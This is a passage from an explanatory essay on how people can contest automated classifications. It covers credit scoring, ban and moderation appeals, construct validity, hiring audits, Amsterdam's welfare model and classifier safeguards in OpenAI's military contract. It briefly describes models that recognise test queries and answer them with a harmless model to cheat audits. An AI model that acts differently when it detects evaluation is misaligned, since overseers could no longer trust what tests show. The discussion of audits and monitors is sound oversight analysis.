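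Whether a limit of 50 queries protects trade secrets depends on the model. The lender's formula consists of four numbers, the constant and three weights, so four well-chosen queries would reveal them all if the lender returned exact probabilities. If it answered only "approve" or "refuse", each query would reveal much less. Even then, if the decision flips at an income between 50,000 and 114,000 euros, an applicant could find that income to the nearest 1,000 euros in six queries. The same number of queries would reveal only a tiny part of a neural network with millions of weights.

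A lender worried about secrecy could disclose less. An applicant whose record falsely shows missed payments needs to know only whether the lender would have approved her without them. People who suspect discrimination, or don't know what went wrong, need answers to many more questions.

People could also use the answers to game the model. Huang and Grote worry that people who are already well off would do this best, which could increase inequality. The risk seems modest for a lender that verifies incomes and credit records, because knowing the formula does not change them. It is much greater in fraud detection, where a criminal could test which false claims get through. Stewart would let only licensed representatives query such systems.

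An organisation might also cheat by recognising test queries and answering them with a harmless model, much like in Slack and colleagues' attack on LIME and SHAP. Stewart compares this to carmakers cheating on emissions tests and suggests unannounced checks by regulators, with penalties for organisations that treat tests differently from real cases.

### Who has to do the work

All these proposals require the person affected to suspect an error, look for it and prove it. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) question why members of the public should have to evaluate models they often cannot avoid. They want organisations to keep records that allow courts, regulators and others to review the whole process, from the decision to buy a system to the handling of complaints.

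The idea comes from English administrative law. A court reviewing an official's decision generally asks whether the official considered all the relevant information, ignored anything irrelevant, and had the facts right, rather than whether the result was right. Reviewers can usually answer these questions about an automated decision without understanding how the model works.

The lender in the example would have to record which credit file it retrieved, which version of the formula it used, what the loan officer saw, and when it sent the letter. A reviewer might then notice that the date of birth on the credit file differs from the one on the application, though keeping good records would not oblige anyone to correct the mistake. Cobbe and colleagues stress that the records should cover what people actually do, since this often differs from the official procedure. They also warn against recording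 everything, because reviewers could miss what matters and the records would threaten people's privacy.

In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue that people should have a legal right to contest individual decisions, in addition to the rules for whole systems that most US proposals focus on. They describe four basic designs for this right, based on two choices. Lawmakers can write precise rules, such as a deadline for a lender's reply, or a general standard, such as a fair hearing. They can also either guarantee only a procedure or add a substantive right. With only a procedure, a rejected loan applicant could insist that somebody reconsider her case. If she also had a right not to be refused because of false data, she could insist on a particular result.

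The GDPR's right to contest is a general standard with very little detail on how a company must respond. The US Fair Credit Billing Act, which Kaminski and Urban also study, is far more precise. If a customer disputes a credit card charge, the card company must normally settle the dispute within two billing cycles and may not try to collect the money in the meantime. A similar rule would have protected the families whose Child Benefit HMRC stopped while they were still gathering evidence.

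Court cases offer some evidence that access to the system matters more than explanations do. Stewart collected 168 legal disputes about algorithmic decisions. Among those with a result, people won 101 of the 109 disputes in which they had obtained evidence about the system, and 1 of the 11 in which they had not. When they had such evidence, they won about equally often whether the organisation had explained its decision well, badly or not at all.

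The real effect of access is probably much smaller. Lawyers tend to turn down cases they can't prove, and courts may grant access because a case is already strong. Stewart also classified all the cases alone and, when in doubt, counted people as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system. People with strong cases were more likely to meet that test.

Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) point out that contesting individual decisions can reveal systemic errors in government programs. One person's challenge helps others only if the agency looks for the same error in their cases instead of quietly correcting only the contested one.

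### Appeals in practice

Most people who contest a classification have no access to the model and only fill in a form. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude AI models, bans accounts for breaking its rules or signing up from a country it does not serve. Banned users can log in and submit an appeal, which Anthropic says its safety staff can investigate. Both bans and appeals rose sharply in the first half of 2026 from the levels Anthropic reported for the previous six months.

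| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans reversed | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals as a share of bans | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| Reversals as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Reversals as a share of bans | 0.12% | 0.37% |

The share of appeals that succeeded more than tripled. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell from these totals whether the company banned more people by mistake, its reviewers became more lenient, or they worked through a backlog of older appeals.

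Neither 10.6% nor 0.37% is the share of bans that were wrong, because about 11 million banned users did not appeal. Assuming the reviewers judged every appeal correctly, Anthropic made 42,000 mistakes if it was right about everyone who didn't appeal, and about 1.2 million if it was wrong about them as often as about those who did. Spammers with thousands of accounts have little reason to appeal, which makes the higher figure less likely. But some innocent users probably gave up without appealing.

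Reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose 100,000 of the appeals came from people who had done nothing wrong, and reviewers restored 40% of their accounts along with 2,000 accounts that deserved the ban. They would again have restored 42,000 accounts in total. To measure the error rate, Anthropic would have to investigate a random sample of all bans, including those nobody appealed. If 5% of bans were wrong, a sample of 1,000 would give an estimate within about 1.4 percentage points.

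The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to consider appeals against their moderation decisions. Platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions users have appealed since the law took effect, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). These figures cover decisions by human moderators as well as classifiers.

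The reversal rate varies widely between companies. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, calculates from the platforms' own reports that they reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the complaints they resolved in the second half of 2025. The rate was 9.6% for YouTube, 46.2% for TikTok, and 93.5% for the shopping site SHEIN. These rates can differ for reasons other than how accurately each company moderates. SHEIN may restore many products once sellers supply missing information, and YouTube may be reluctant to admit errors. YouTube also imposed about 1.5 million suspensions for complaints it considered clearly unfounded, so it may receive more appeals without merit, or it may dismiss appeals too quickly.

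Users who lose a complaint can go to an independent dispute body, but very few do. Maynard counts 14,989 such disputes in the same half-year, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided. The bodies ruled against the platform in 85.5% of the cases they resolved, but platforms do not have to follow their decisions.

Many of these rulings don't show that a platform was wrong. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the dispute bodies, received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026 (Euronews, 2026). If a platform doesn't supply the disputed content in an eligible case, the Centre rules for the user by default. The DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* reports that the Centre had made more than 7,000 default decisions and about 3,000 in which it could examine the content.

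When the Centre does see the content, its rulings are more informative. According to Euronews, the Centre reviewed 1,400 decisions to leave up posts that users had reported as hate speech and overturned 70% of them. The people contesting these decisions had not written the posts, and the errors were false negatives.

The evidence is weakest for people who have lost their accounts. According to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), platforms were unable or unwilling to provide the content in the vast majority of suspension cases. Users can win such a case without anyone checking whether the suspension was a mistake.

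## Who decides whether a classifier is the right one

In most successful challenges to a classification, the challenger accepts the deployer's rule and shows that someone applied it to the wrong facts. Suppose a man with a flawless credit record asks the invented lender for a loan. The formula gives him a 65% chance of repaying, and the lender refuses him because it requires 70%. Even if every number in his refusal letter is correct, the refusal could be a mistake if repayment is the wrong thing to predict, if the lender should have had a third option, such as a smaller loan, or if 70% is too high. An explanation of his case can't settle this, because it starts from the target, categories and threshold the lender chose.

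### What the target stands for

Nobody can directly observe creditworthiness, a teacher's effectiveness or a patient's need for care, so developers measure something else instead. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) call such qualities constructs. Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the construct its users have in mind.

The best-known failure is the US healthcare algorithm that used cost as a stand-in for need. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the cutoff for automatic referral to extra help, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients made up 17.7% of those who received the help, and removing the disparity would have raised their share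 to 46.5%.

The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so a test against actual costs would not have revealed the problem. A patient who asked why she was left out could have received the faithful explanation that her expected costs were too low. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing scores with patients' health. They also trained their own models on the same data with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group in the model that predicted total costs, and 26.7% in the one that predicted chronic conditions.

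Jacobs and Wallach list seven aspects of construct validity. Their examples include a widely used US system that rates teachers by changes in their students' test scores.

| Aspect | Question | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | A teacher's score swings wildly from year to year |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | Costs reflect access to care as well as illness |
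| Convergent | Does it agree with other good measures? | A teacher with excellent reviews gets a low score |
| Discriminant | Does it pick up something it shouldn't? | Few of the patients chosen for extra care are Black, despite their worse average health |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that the model didn't use? | Patients with equal predicted costs differ in health |
| Hypothesis | Does it support what we already know about the construct? | Unstable scores fit few sensible claims about good teaching |
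| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Sicker patients miss out on help |

A measure also has to be reliable, giving similar results when what it measures has not changed. Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years of experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. In the UK, the Universal Credit benefits system counted income over a rolling month that began when a person claimed. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and so lose benefits. Jacobs and Wallach point out that the developers could have found this problem by checking whether a claimant's measured income depended on the starting date.

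Lenders often use repayment as the target. Wang and colleagues report that the US lender Upstart predicts repayment or future salary as a stand-in for creditworthiness. Repayment is a sensible target for a lender that only wants its money back, but it would be a poor one for a public bank whose purpose is to help people, because a borrower who repays by skipping meals counts as a success. Jacobs and Wallach want organisations to separate disputes about how to measure something from disputes about what they should measure. Disputes about what to measure are about values, and people without statistical training are more likely to be able to join in if these disputes aren't hidden in the mathematics.

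The categories can fail even when the target is reasonable. A university might label students "at risk" if they are likely to drop out, but that label would cover both a failing student and one moving to another city, and tutoring would help only the first. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) describes how Viana Ferguson, a former Facebook moderator, came across a photo of a Black child in a white family, with a caption implying that the child was their pet. She could not persuade a manager to remove it, apparently because no rule covered an insult that came from the picture and caption together. An accurate classifier trained to follow those rules would also have left the post up.

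### What the threshold assumes

If a lender knows how much it gains from a repaid loan and loses on a default, it can calculate its threshold. For an applicant who repays with probability p, the average profit from approval is

p × gain − (1 − p) × loss

A refusal brings in nothing, so approval pays when this is at least zero, which means

p ≥ loss / (loss + gain)

A threshold of 0.7 implies that a default costs the lender 7/3 of what it earns on a repaid loan. If it earns 900 euros on each repaid loan and loses 2,100 on each default, it would lose an average of 150 euros per loan to applicants with a 65% chance of repaying. It would earn an average of about 93 euros per loan to applicants like the woman with the false missed payments, whose true chance is 73.1%.

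The formula leaves out both applicants' own interests. Suppose a loan that the man repays is worth 600 euros to him, for instance because it lets him buy a car and reach a better job. If the lender counted this as part of the gain, the threshold would fall to 2,100 / 3,600, or about 58%, and he would get the loan. But if a default would cost him 1,400 euros and the lender counted that too, the threshold would return to 3,500 / 5,000, or 70%. Counting borrowers' interests can therefore make a lender stricter or more generous, depending on how much a default would hurt them.

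The formula also treats the chance of repayment as fixed. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues point out in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023) that a higher interest rate can make repayment less likely, and that different repayment options can change the default rate. A lender that offered the man smaller instalments might raise his chance of repayment above 70% without changing the threshold.

When a court decides whether to detain a defendant before trial, the losses are much harder to compare. If detention would prevent a crime, it is justified on this reasoning only when

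probability of the crime ≥ harm of detention / harm of the crime

Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson tried to estimate these harms by asking people whether they would rather be the victim of certain crimes or spend various periods in jail. According to Narayanan, they concluded that even short detention is so harmful that no existing risk tool can identify people who warrant it. Other survey questions might give different answers, but this method at least counts the detained person's loss, which most comparisons between judges and algorithms leave out.

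A threshold also depends on the scores meaning what they appear to mean. Wang and colleagues describe the Public Safety Assessment, a US pretrial tool built on data from 1.5 million cases in about 300 jurisdictions. In some places that use it, the rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in those data. Courts there that apply the standard thresholds detain too many people, even if everyone agrees on how to weigh safety against liberty.

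### Whether to predict at all

Wang and colleagues question predictive optimization, which they define as using machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. The lender's formula qualifies if the lender fitted its weights to past loans. A program that applies handwritten benefit rules does not qualify, and neither does one that learns to grade essays as human graders would.

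From 387 reports, articles and web pages, they collected 47 possible examples and studied eight, including COMPAS, Upstart and the healthcare algorithm. They argue that seven flaws recur:

- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. Setting a higher bail because someone seems likely to reoffend can itself make reoffending more likely.
- The target may differ from what the deployer cares about.
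- The people in the training data may differ from the people the model judges.
- Some social outcomes are hard to predict with any method.
- Performance can differ between groups in ways that no adjustment to the model fully fixes.
- A proper appeals process costs money, which reduces the savings that justified automation.
- People change their behaviour to suit the model. A proposed US score for allocating kidneys would have favoured patients who were likely to live longer after a transplant, which gave people with kidney disease a reason not to protect their kidneys while they were young.

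These flaws undermine the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that developers promise. Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems are illegitimate unless the developer and deployer can justify them, and they provide 27 questions to answer before deployment. They accept some applications. A travel agency that predicts who might want a holiday needs much less justification than a court that detains people, because the stakes are lower and the customer can go elsewhere.

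They suggest several alternatives. An agency could return to rules based on a few categories, such as age or occupation, that the public can understand and debate. It could also set a minimum standard and hold a lottery among the people who meet it, which would be more honest when nobody can predict who will do best. A lottery would be unsuitable for setting bail, where equal treatment matters more. Sometimes the best response is to increase the supply of the scarce resource.

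That last option can also reach more people in need than a better model would. Suppose a city has 100,000 euros, help costs 1,000 euros per person, and half of the people chosen by its simple rule need it. The city helps 100 people, 50 of them in need. If it spends 20,000 euros on a model that raises the share to 60%, it can help only 80 people, 48 of them in need. If the model raised the share to 65%, the city would reach 52 people in need, and the model would be worth buying. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023) works out general conditions for when better prediction is worth more than wider access.

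Some economists are far more optimistic about prediction. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) estimated the social return on algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education. In each case they found large benefits at no net cost to the government, which they call a "free lunch". An earlier simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues suggested that using predictions in bail decisions could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. Ludwig and colleagues nonetheless recommend more development and careful evaluation rather than immediate expansion.

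Kleinberg and others also argue that many policy problems need only a prediction. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs to know if it will rain, and carrying the umbrella doesn't affect the weather. Wang and colleagues reply that they have found no social problem of this kind, because the effect of a decision on the person always matters. But they accept that ordinary rules have serious weaknesses. Officials often adopt them without testing whether they work, and well-organised interest groups can get rules that favour their members.

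The evidence for a general presumption against prediction is uneven. Wang and colleagues chose the eight systems because they were consequential, so those systems may not represent the other 39. For Velogica, a life insurance tool, the evidence for all seven flaws is partial or circumstantial. For Upstart, the researchers found concrete evidence only that its outcomes are hard to predict. They blame much of the lack of evidence on company secrecy. That secrecy is a good reason to put the burden of proof on the companies, but it doesn't show that every system has every flaw.

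By limiting their argument to predictions of the future, they also leave out some of the harm. HMRC's travel match concerned where people already lived, yet it stopped payments to thousands of eligible families. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) similarly argues that a blanket distinction between predicting crimes and identifying past ones is too crude to explain which policing tools are objectionable.

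There is more agreement about how to evaluate these systems. All four researchers who wrote *Against Predictive Optimization* later signed a research agenda with a larger group. The agenda, as *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025) describes it, treats introducing such a system as a change of policy, which agencies should compare with how they would otherwise make the decision. For the lender, the fair comparison is with what its loan officers would do without the formula.

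### Vendors, agencies and courts

Much of the time, the vendor makes these choices. Wang and colleagues argue that a public agency that buys a decision-making system in effect delegates policy to the company that built it, often without realising it. For example, a private company built COMPAS and defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Developers may also choose whichever target is easiest to get data on. Narayanan adds that using algorithms to allocate organs has shifted priorities towards maximising total benefit, with little public awareness or debate.

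An agency could keep control by stating its goals before it asks for a model, but Narayanan doubts that it can do this fully. He cites the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in a 1959 paper that officials discover how much they value, say, speed over accuracy only when they choose between specific policies. It might work better to show officials several models with different targets and thresholds, explain whom each would help and harm, and let them revise their goals. Coston and Kawakami (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, also propose questions that organisations should work through when deciding whether to build a model.

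Courts tend to get involved late, and they are often more willing to examine the procedure than the measure. Teachers in Houston sued their school district over the rating system that Jacobs and Wallach discuss. In 2017 a federal judge rejected their argument that the scores were too poor a measure to be rational, but allowed a trial on their claim that they could not check the scores because the vendor kept its method secret. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify. This gave the teachers much of what they wanted, without a ruling on whether the scores measured good teaching.

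### New York City's hiring audits

New York City gives auditors part of the job of evaluating hiring classifiers. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, employers may use certain automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates about the tool.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If a tool advances 20% of men and 15% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city's law does not prohibit employers from using a tool with a low ratio.

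A good ratio doesn't show that the tool works either. A program that picked candidates at random would advance men and women at nearly the same rate and pass a bias audit easily. Narayanan writes that, as far as he knows, vendors of hiring tools have never allowed independent audits of whether their products predict job performance. When journalists tested one video interview tool, adding a bookshelf to the background or glasses to the candidate changed the score a lot. A bias audit would not detect such changes unless they affected groups differently. As Barach points out, a rejected candidate also can't learn from the ratio whether bias affected her own result.

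Compliance seems to have been poor. Researchers who checked 391 employers in early 2024 found only 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. They could not tell how many of the rest were breaking the law, because the law covers only tools that replace human judgment or weigh heavily in it, and each employer decides whether its own tool qualifies. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement was ineffective. The city reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. The city received only two complaints in two years, but candidates who don't know that a tool scored them are unlikely to complain.

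### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam went much further than New York's law requires. The city wanted a model to select welfare applications for investigation without repeating the injustices of the childcare benefits scandal. Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw* described in a 2025 investigation how the city built one called Smart Check. It was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model people can read, and its 15 inputs did not include nationality, gender or age. The city tested it for bias, hired outside reviewers and consulted a council that represents welfare recipients.

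The developers first had to decide what would count as fair, and a model usually can't satisfy every reasonable definition. In the invented example below, a model estimates that each person has either a 60% or a 20% chance of having made a serious error, and the city investigates everyone with a 60% estimate. The percentages are exactly right for both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
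| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Investigated (60% score) | 500 | 250 |
| Investigated without having made an error | 200 | 100 |
| All people without an error | 600 | 700 |
| Share of these whom the city investigates | 33% | 14% |

A score means the same thing in both groups, yet people in Group A who did nothing wrong are more than twice as likely to face an investigation. Equalizing the two groups' chances of wrongful investigation would require treating people with the same score differently or making the scores inaccurate. This conflict arises whenever the groups' error rates differ and the model is imperfect. Amsterdam chose to spread wrongful investigations evenly.

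An early version wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch ones. The developers largely removed the difference on their test data by giving some past cases more weight in training. In a live pilot in 2023, however, the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at finding applications that needed investigating. The city ended the project later that year.

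The council of welfare recipients had opposed the project from early on. Its members objected to the city treating applicants as suspects and asked why it was building such a model at all. Measuring bias could not settle that question. The pilot did protect people, because the city had decided in advance to test the model on new applications and was willing to abandon it. Amsterdam had more control than most deployers because it built the model itself. An agency that had bought a finished product might have found it harder to get the data for such a test, or to explain to taxpayers why it was abandoning the product.

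### Letting affected people choose

The Amsterdam council could advise but not decide. Researchers have tried giving the people affected more direct influence. In a 2019 project called WeBuildAI, Min Kyung Lee and colleagues worked with a Pittsburgh charity that delivers donated food. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff each compared pairs of possible deliveries, and the researchers built a model of each participant's priorities. When a donation arrived, the system treated each model's output as a vote on where it should go. The researchers report that this made the distribution fairer and exposed inconsistencies in how staff had been deciding.

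Participation can also change a classifier's categories. Moderation classifiers usually learn from the majority opinion of the people who label posts as toxic or acceptable, so a minority that finds a post threatening doesn't affect the result. In 2022 Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced "jury learning", in which a model predicts how each labeller would judge a post, and whoever deploys the model chooses whose judgments count. For example, a platform could require that half of the jury for posts about women be women. The juries that moderators and other practitioners chose changed 14% of the classifications.

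Neither project hands over full control. In Pittsburgh, the researchers decided which facts about a delivery participants could consider, and a platform that uses jury learning still picks the jury. The jurors never see the post, because a model predicts their votes. It is also unclear how well these approaches would work when the people affected have opposing interests, as lenders and borrowers do. If only rejected applicants voted on the lender's threshold, they would have good reason to lower it, and other borrowers might pay for the extra defaults through higher interest rates.

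Narayanan would leave such conflicts to democratic politics, and argues that a fairness rule the public does not accept will meet fierce resistance, however well philosophers defend it. But welfare applicants and defendants are often unpopular, so a majority may be content with thresholds that harm them. Legal rights can limit what a majority may choose, which is one reason to involve courts even if they are reluctant to judge a classifier's validity.

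### Classifiers that police a military contract

AI companies also use classifiers to enforce their own rules, usually with a smaller model that checks users' requests to a larger model and the larger model's answers. Users may notice when such a classifier blocks a request or triggers a ban, but they rarely learn what it was built to detect or what threshold it uses. The same applies when the user is a government and the people at risk are third parties.

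On 27 February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply its models to the US Department of War for classified work. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines" against mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit". The company plans to verify compliance partly by "running and updating classifiers", and it keeps "full discretion over our safety stack" (its technical safeguards). The models run only in the cloud, and OpenAI staff with security clearances monitor their use.

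Outsiders can check some of the contract's wording, and the published terms are narrower than the red lines. The system may not "independently direct" autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control, or take over other high-stakes decisions where law or policy requires human approval. This clause doesn't prevent the department from automating decisions that no law or policy requires a person to approve. After public criticism, OpenAI added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of US persons, including through data bought from companies, and the department confirmed that agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement.

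Outsiders can't check the classifiers. OpenAI has not published the classifiers' categories, thresholds or error rates for this work, and its account of the agreement mentions no outside auditor. As of March 2026, the full contract was not public either, according to *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* (Glover, 2026).

Surveillance is difficult to measure. An analyst might ask a model to match two lists of addresses, and the request looks the same whether the addresses belong to foreign suppliers or American protesters. Whether surveillance is "mass" depends on thousands of requests taken together, so a classifier that evaluates each one separately could miss it.

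The threshold is equally hard to set. Suppose 10 of every million requests cross a red line, and a classifier catches 9 of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Staff would have to review about 10,000 false alarms to find the 9 violations. OpenAI could reduce the workload by raising the threshold, but would then miss more violations. The department is a paying customer and can complain about delays from false alarms, but the people affected by missed violations may never know they were being watched.

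OpenAI mainly argues that technical controls protect people better than promises do. Katrina Mulligan, its head of national security partnerships, says the department was willing to let the company build its models however it wanted and refuse any request, but would not let it govern military operations through usage policies. On this view, a classifier that blocks a request is more reliable than a clause that someone has to enforce afterwards. Keeping control also lets the company improve its safeguards as it learns how people use the models. Axios' *OpenAI reaches agreement with Pentagon to use AI models* reports that Sam Altman told employees this was one of the company's aims. OpenAI adds that the contract refers to surveillance and weapons laws as they stand today, so later changes to those laws would not loosen the contract's limits.

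Critics doubt that the limits are firm enough for classifiers to enforce. The contract permits "all lawful purposes", and existing law lets the government buy and analyse a great deal of data about Americans. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, points out that past intelligence scandals came with legal memos declaring the programmes lawful. Sarah Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, thinks words such as "unconstrained" leave room for uses that the public would expect the contract to forbid. An unnamed source told The Verge that restricting the models to the cloud offers little protection, because mass surveillance and much of the work of identifying and tracking targets happen there anyway. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware work, resigned in March and said these limits "deserved more deliberation than they got".

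Government officials raised a different objection in their dispute with Anthropic, which had asked for outright bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. They argued that a private company has no right to dictate how the country conducts national security operations. OpenAI's arrangement doesn't fully avoid this problem, since a company that controls the classifiers can still block lawful military requests. It can also relax them without telling the public. The only remedy OpenAI mentions for a violation is ending the contract, which would mean losing a customer.

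Independent audits are possible even where secrecy rules out public ones. Inspectors with security clearances who work for neither OpenAI nor the department could submit requests they know are forbidden, mixed with similar-looking permitted ones, and measure what share of each the classifiers block. They could publish those two percentages without revealing any operation. To judge whether the classifiers were designed to detect the right thing, they would also need to see how OpenAI had defined surveillance, and they would need the authority to object.
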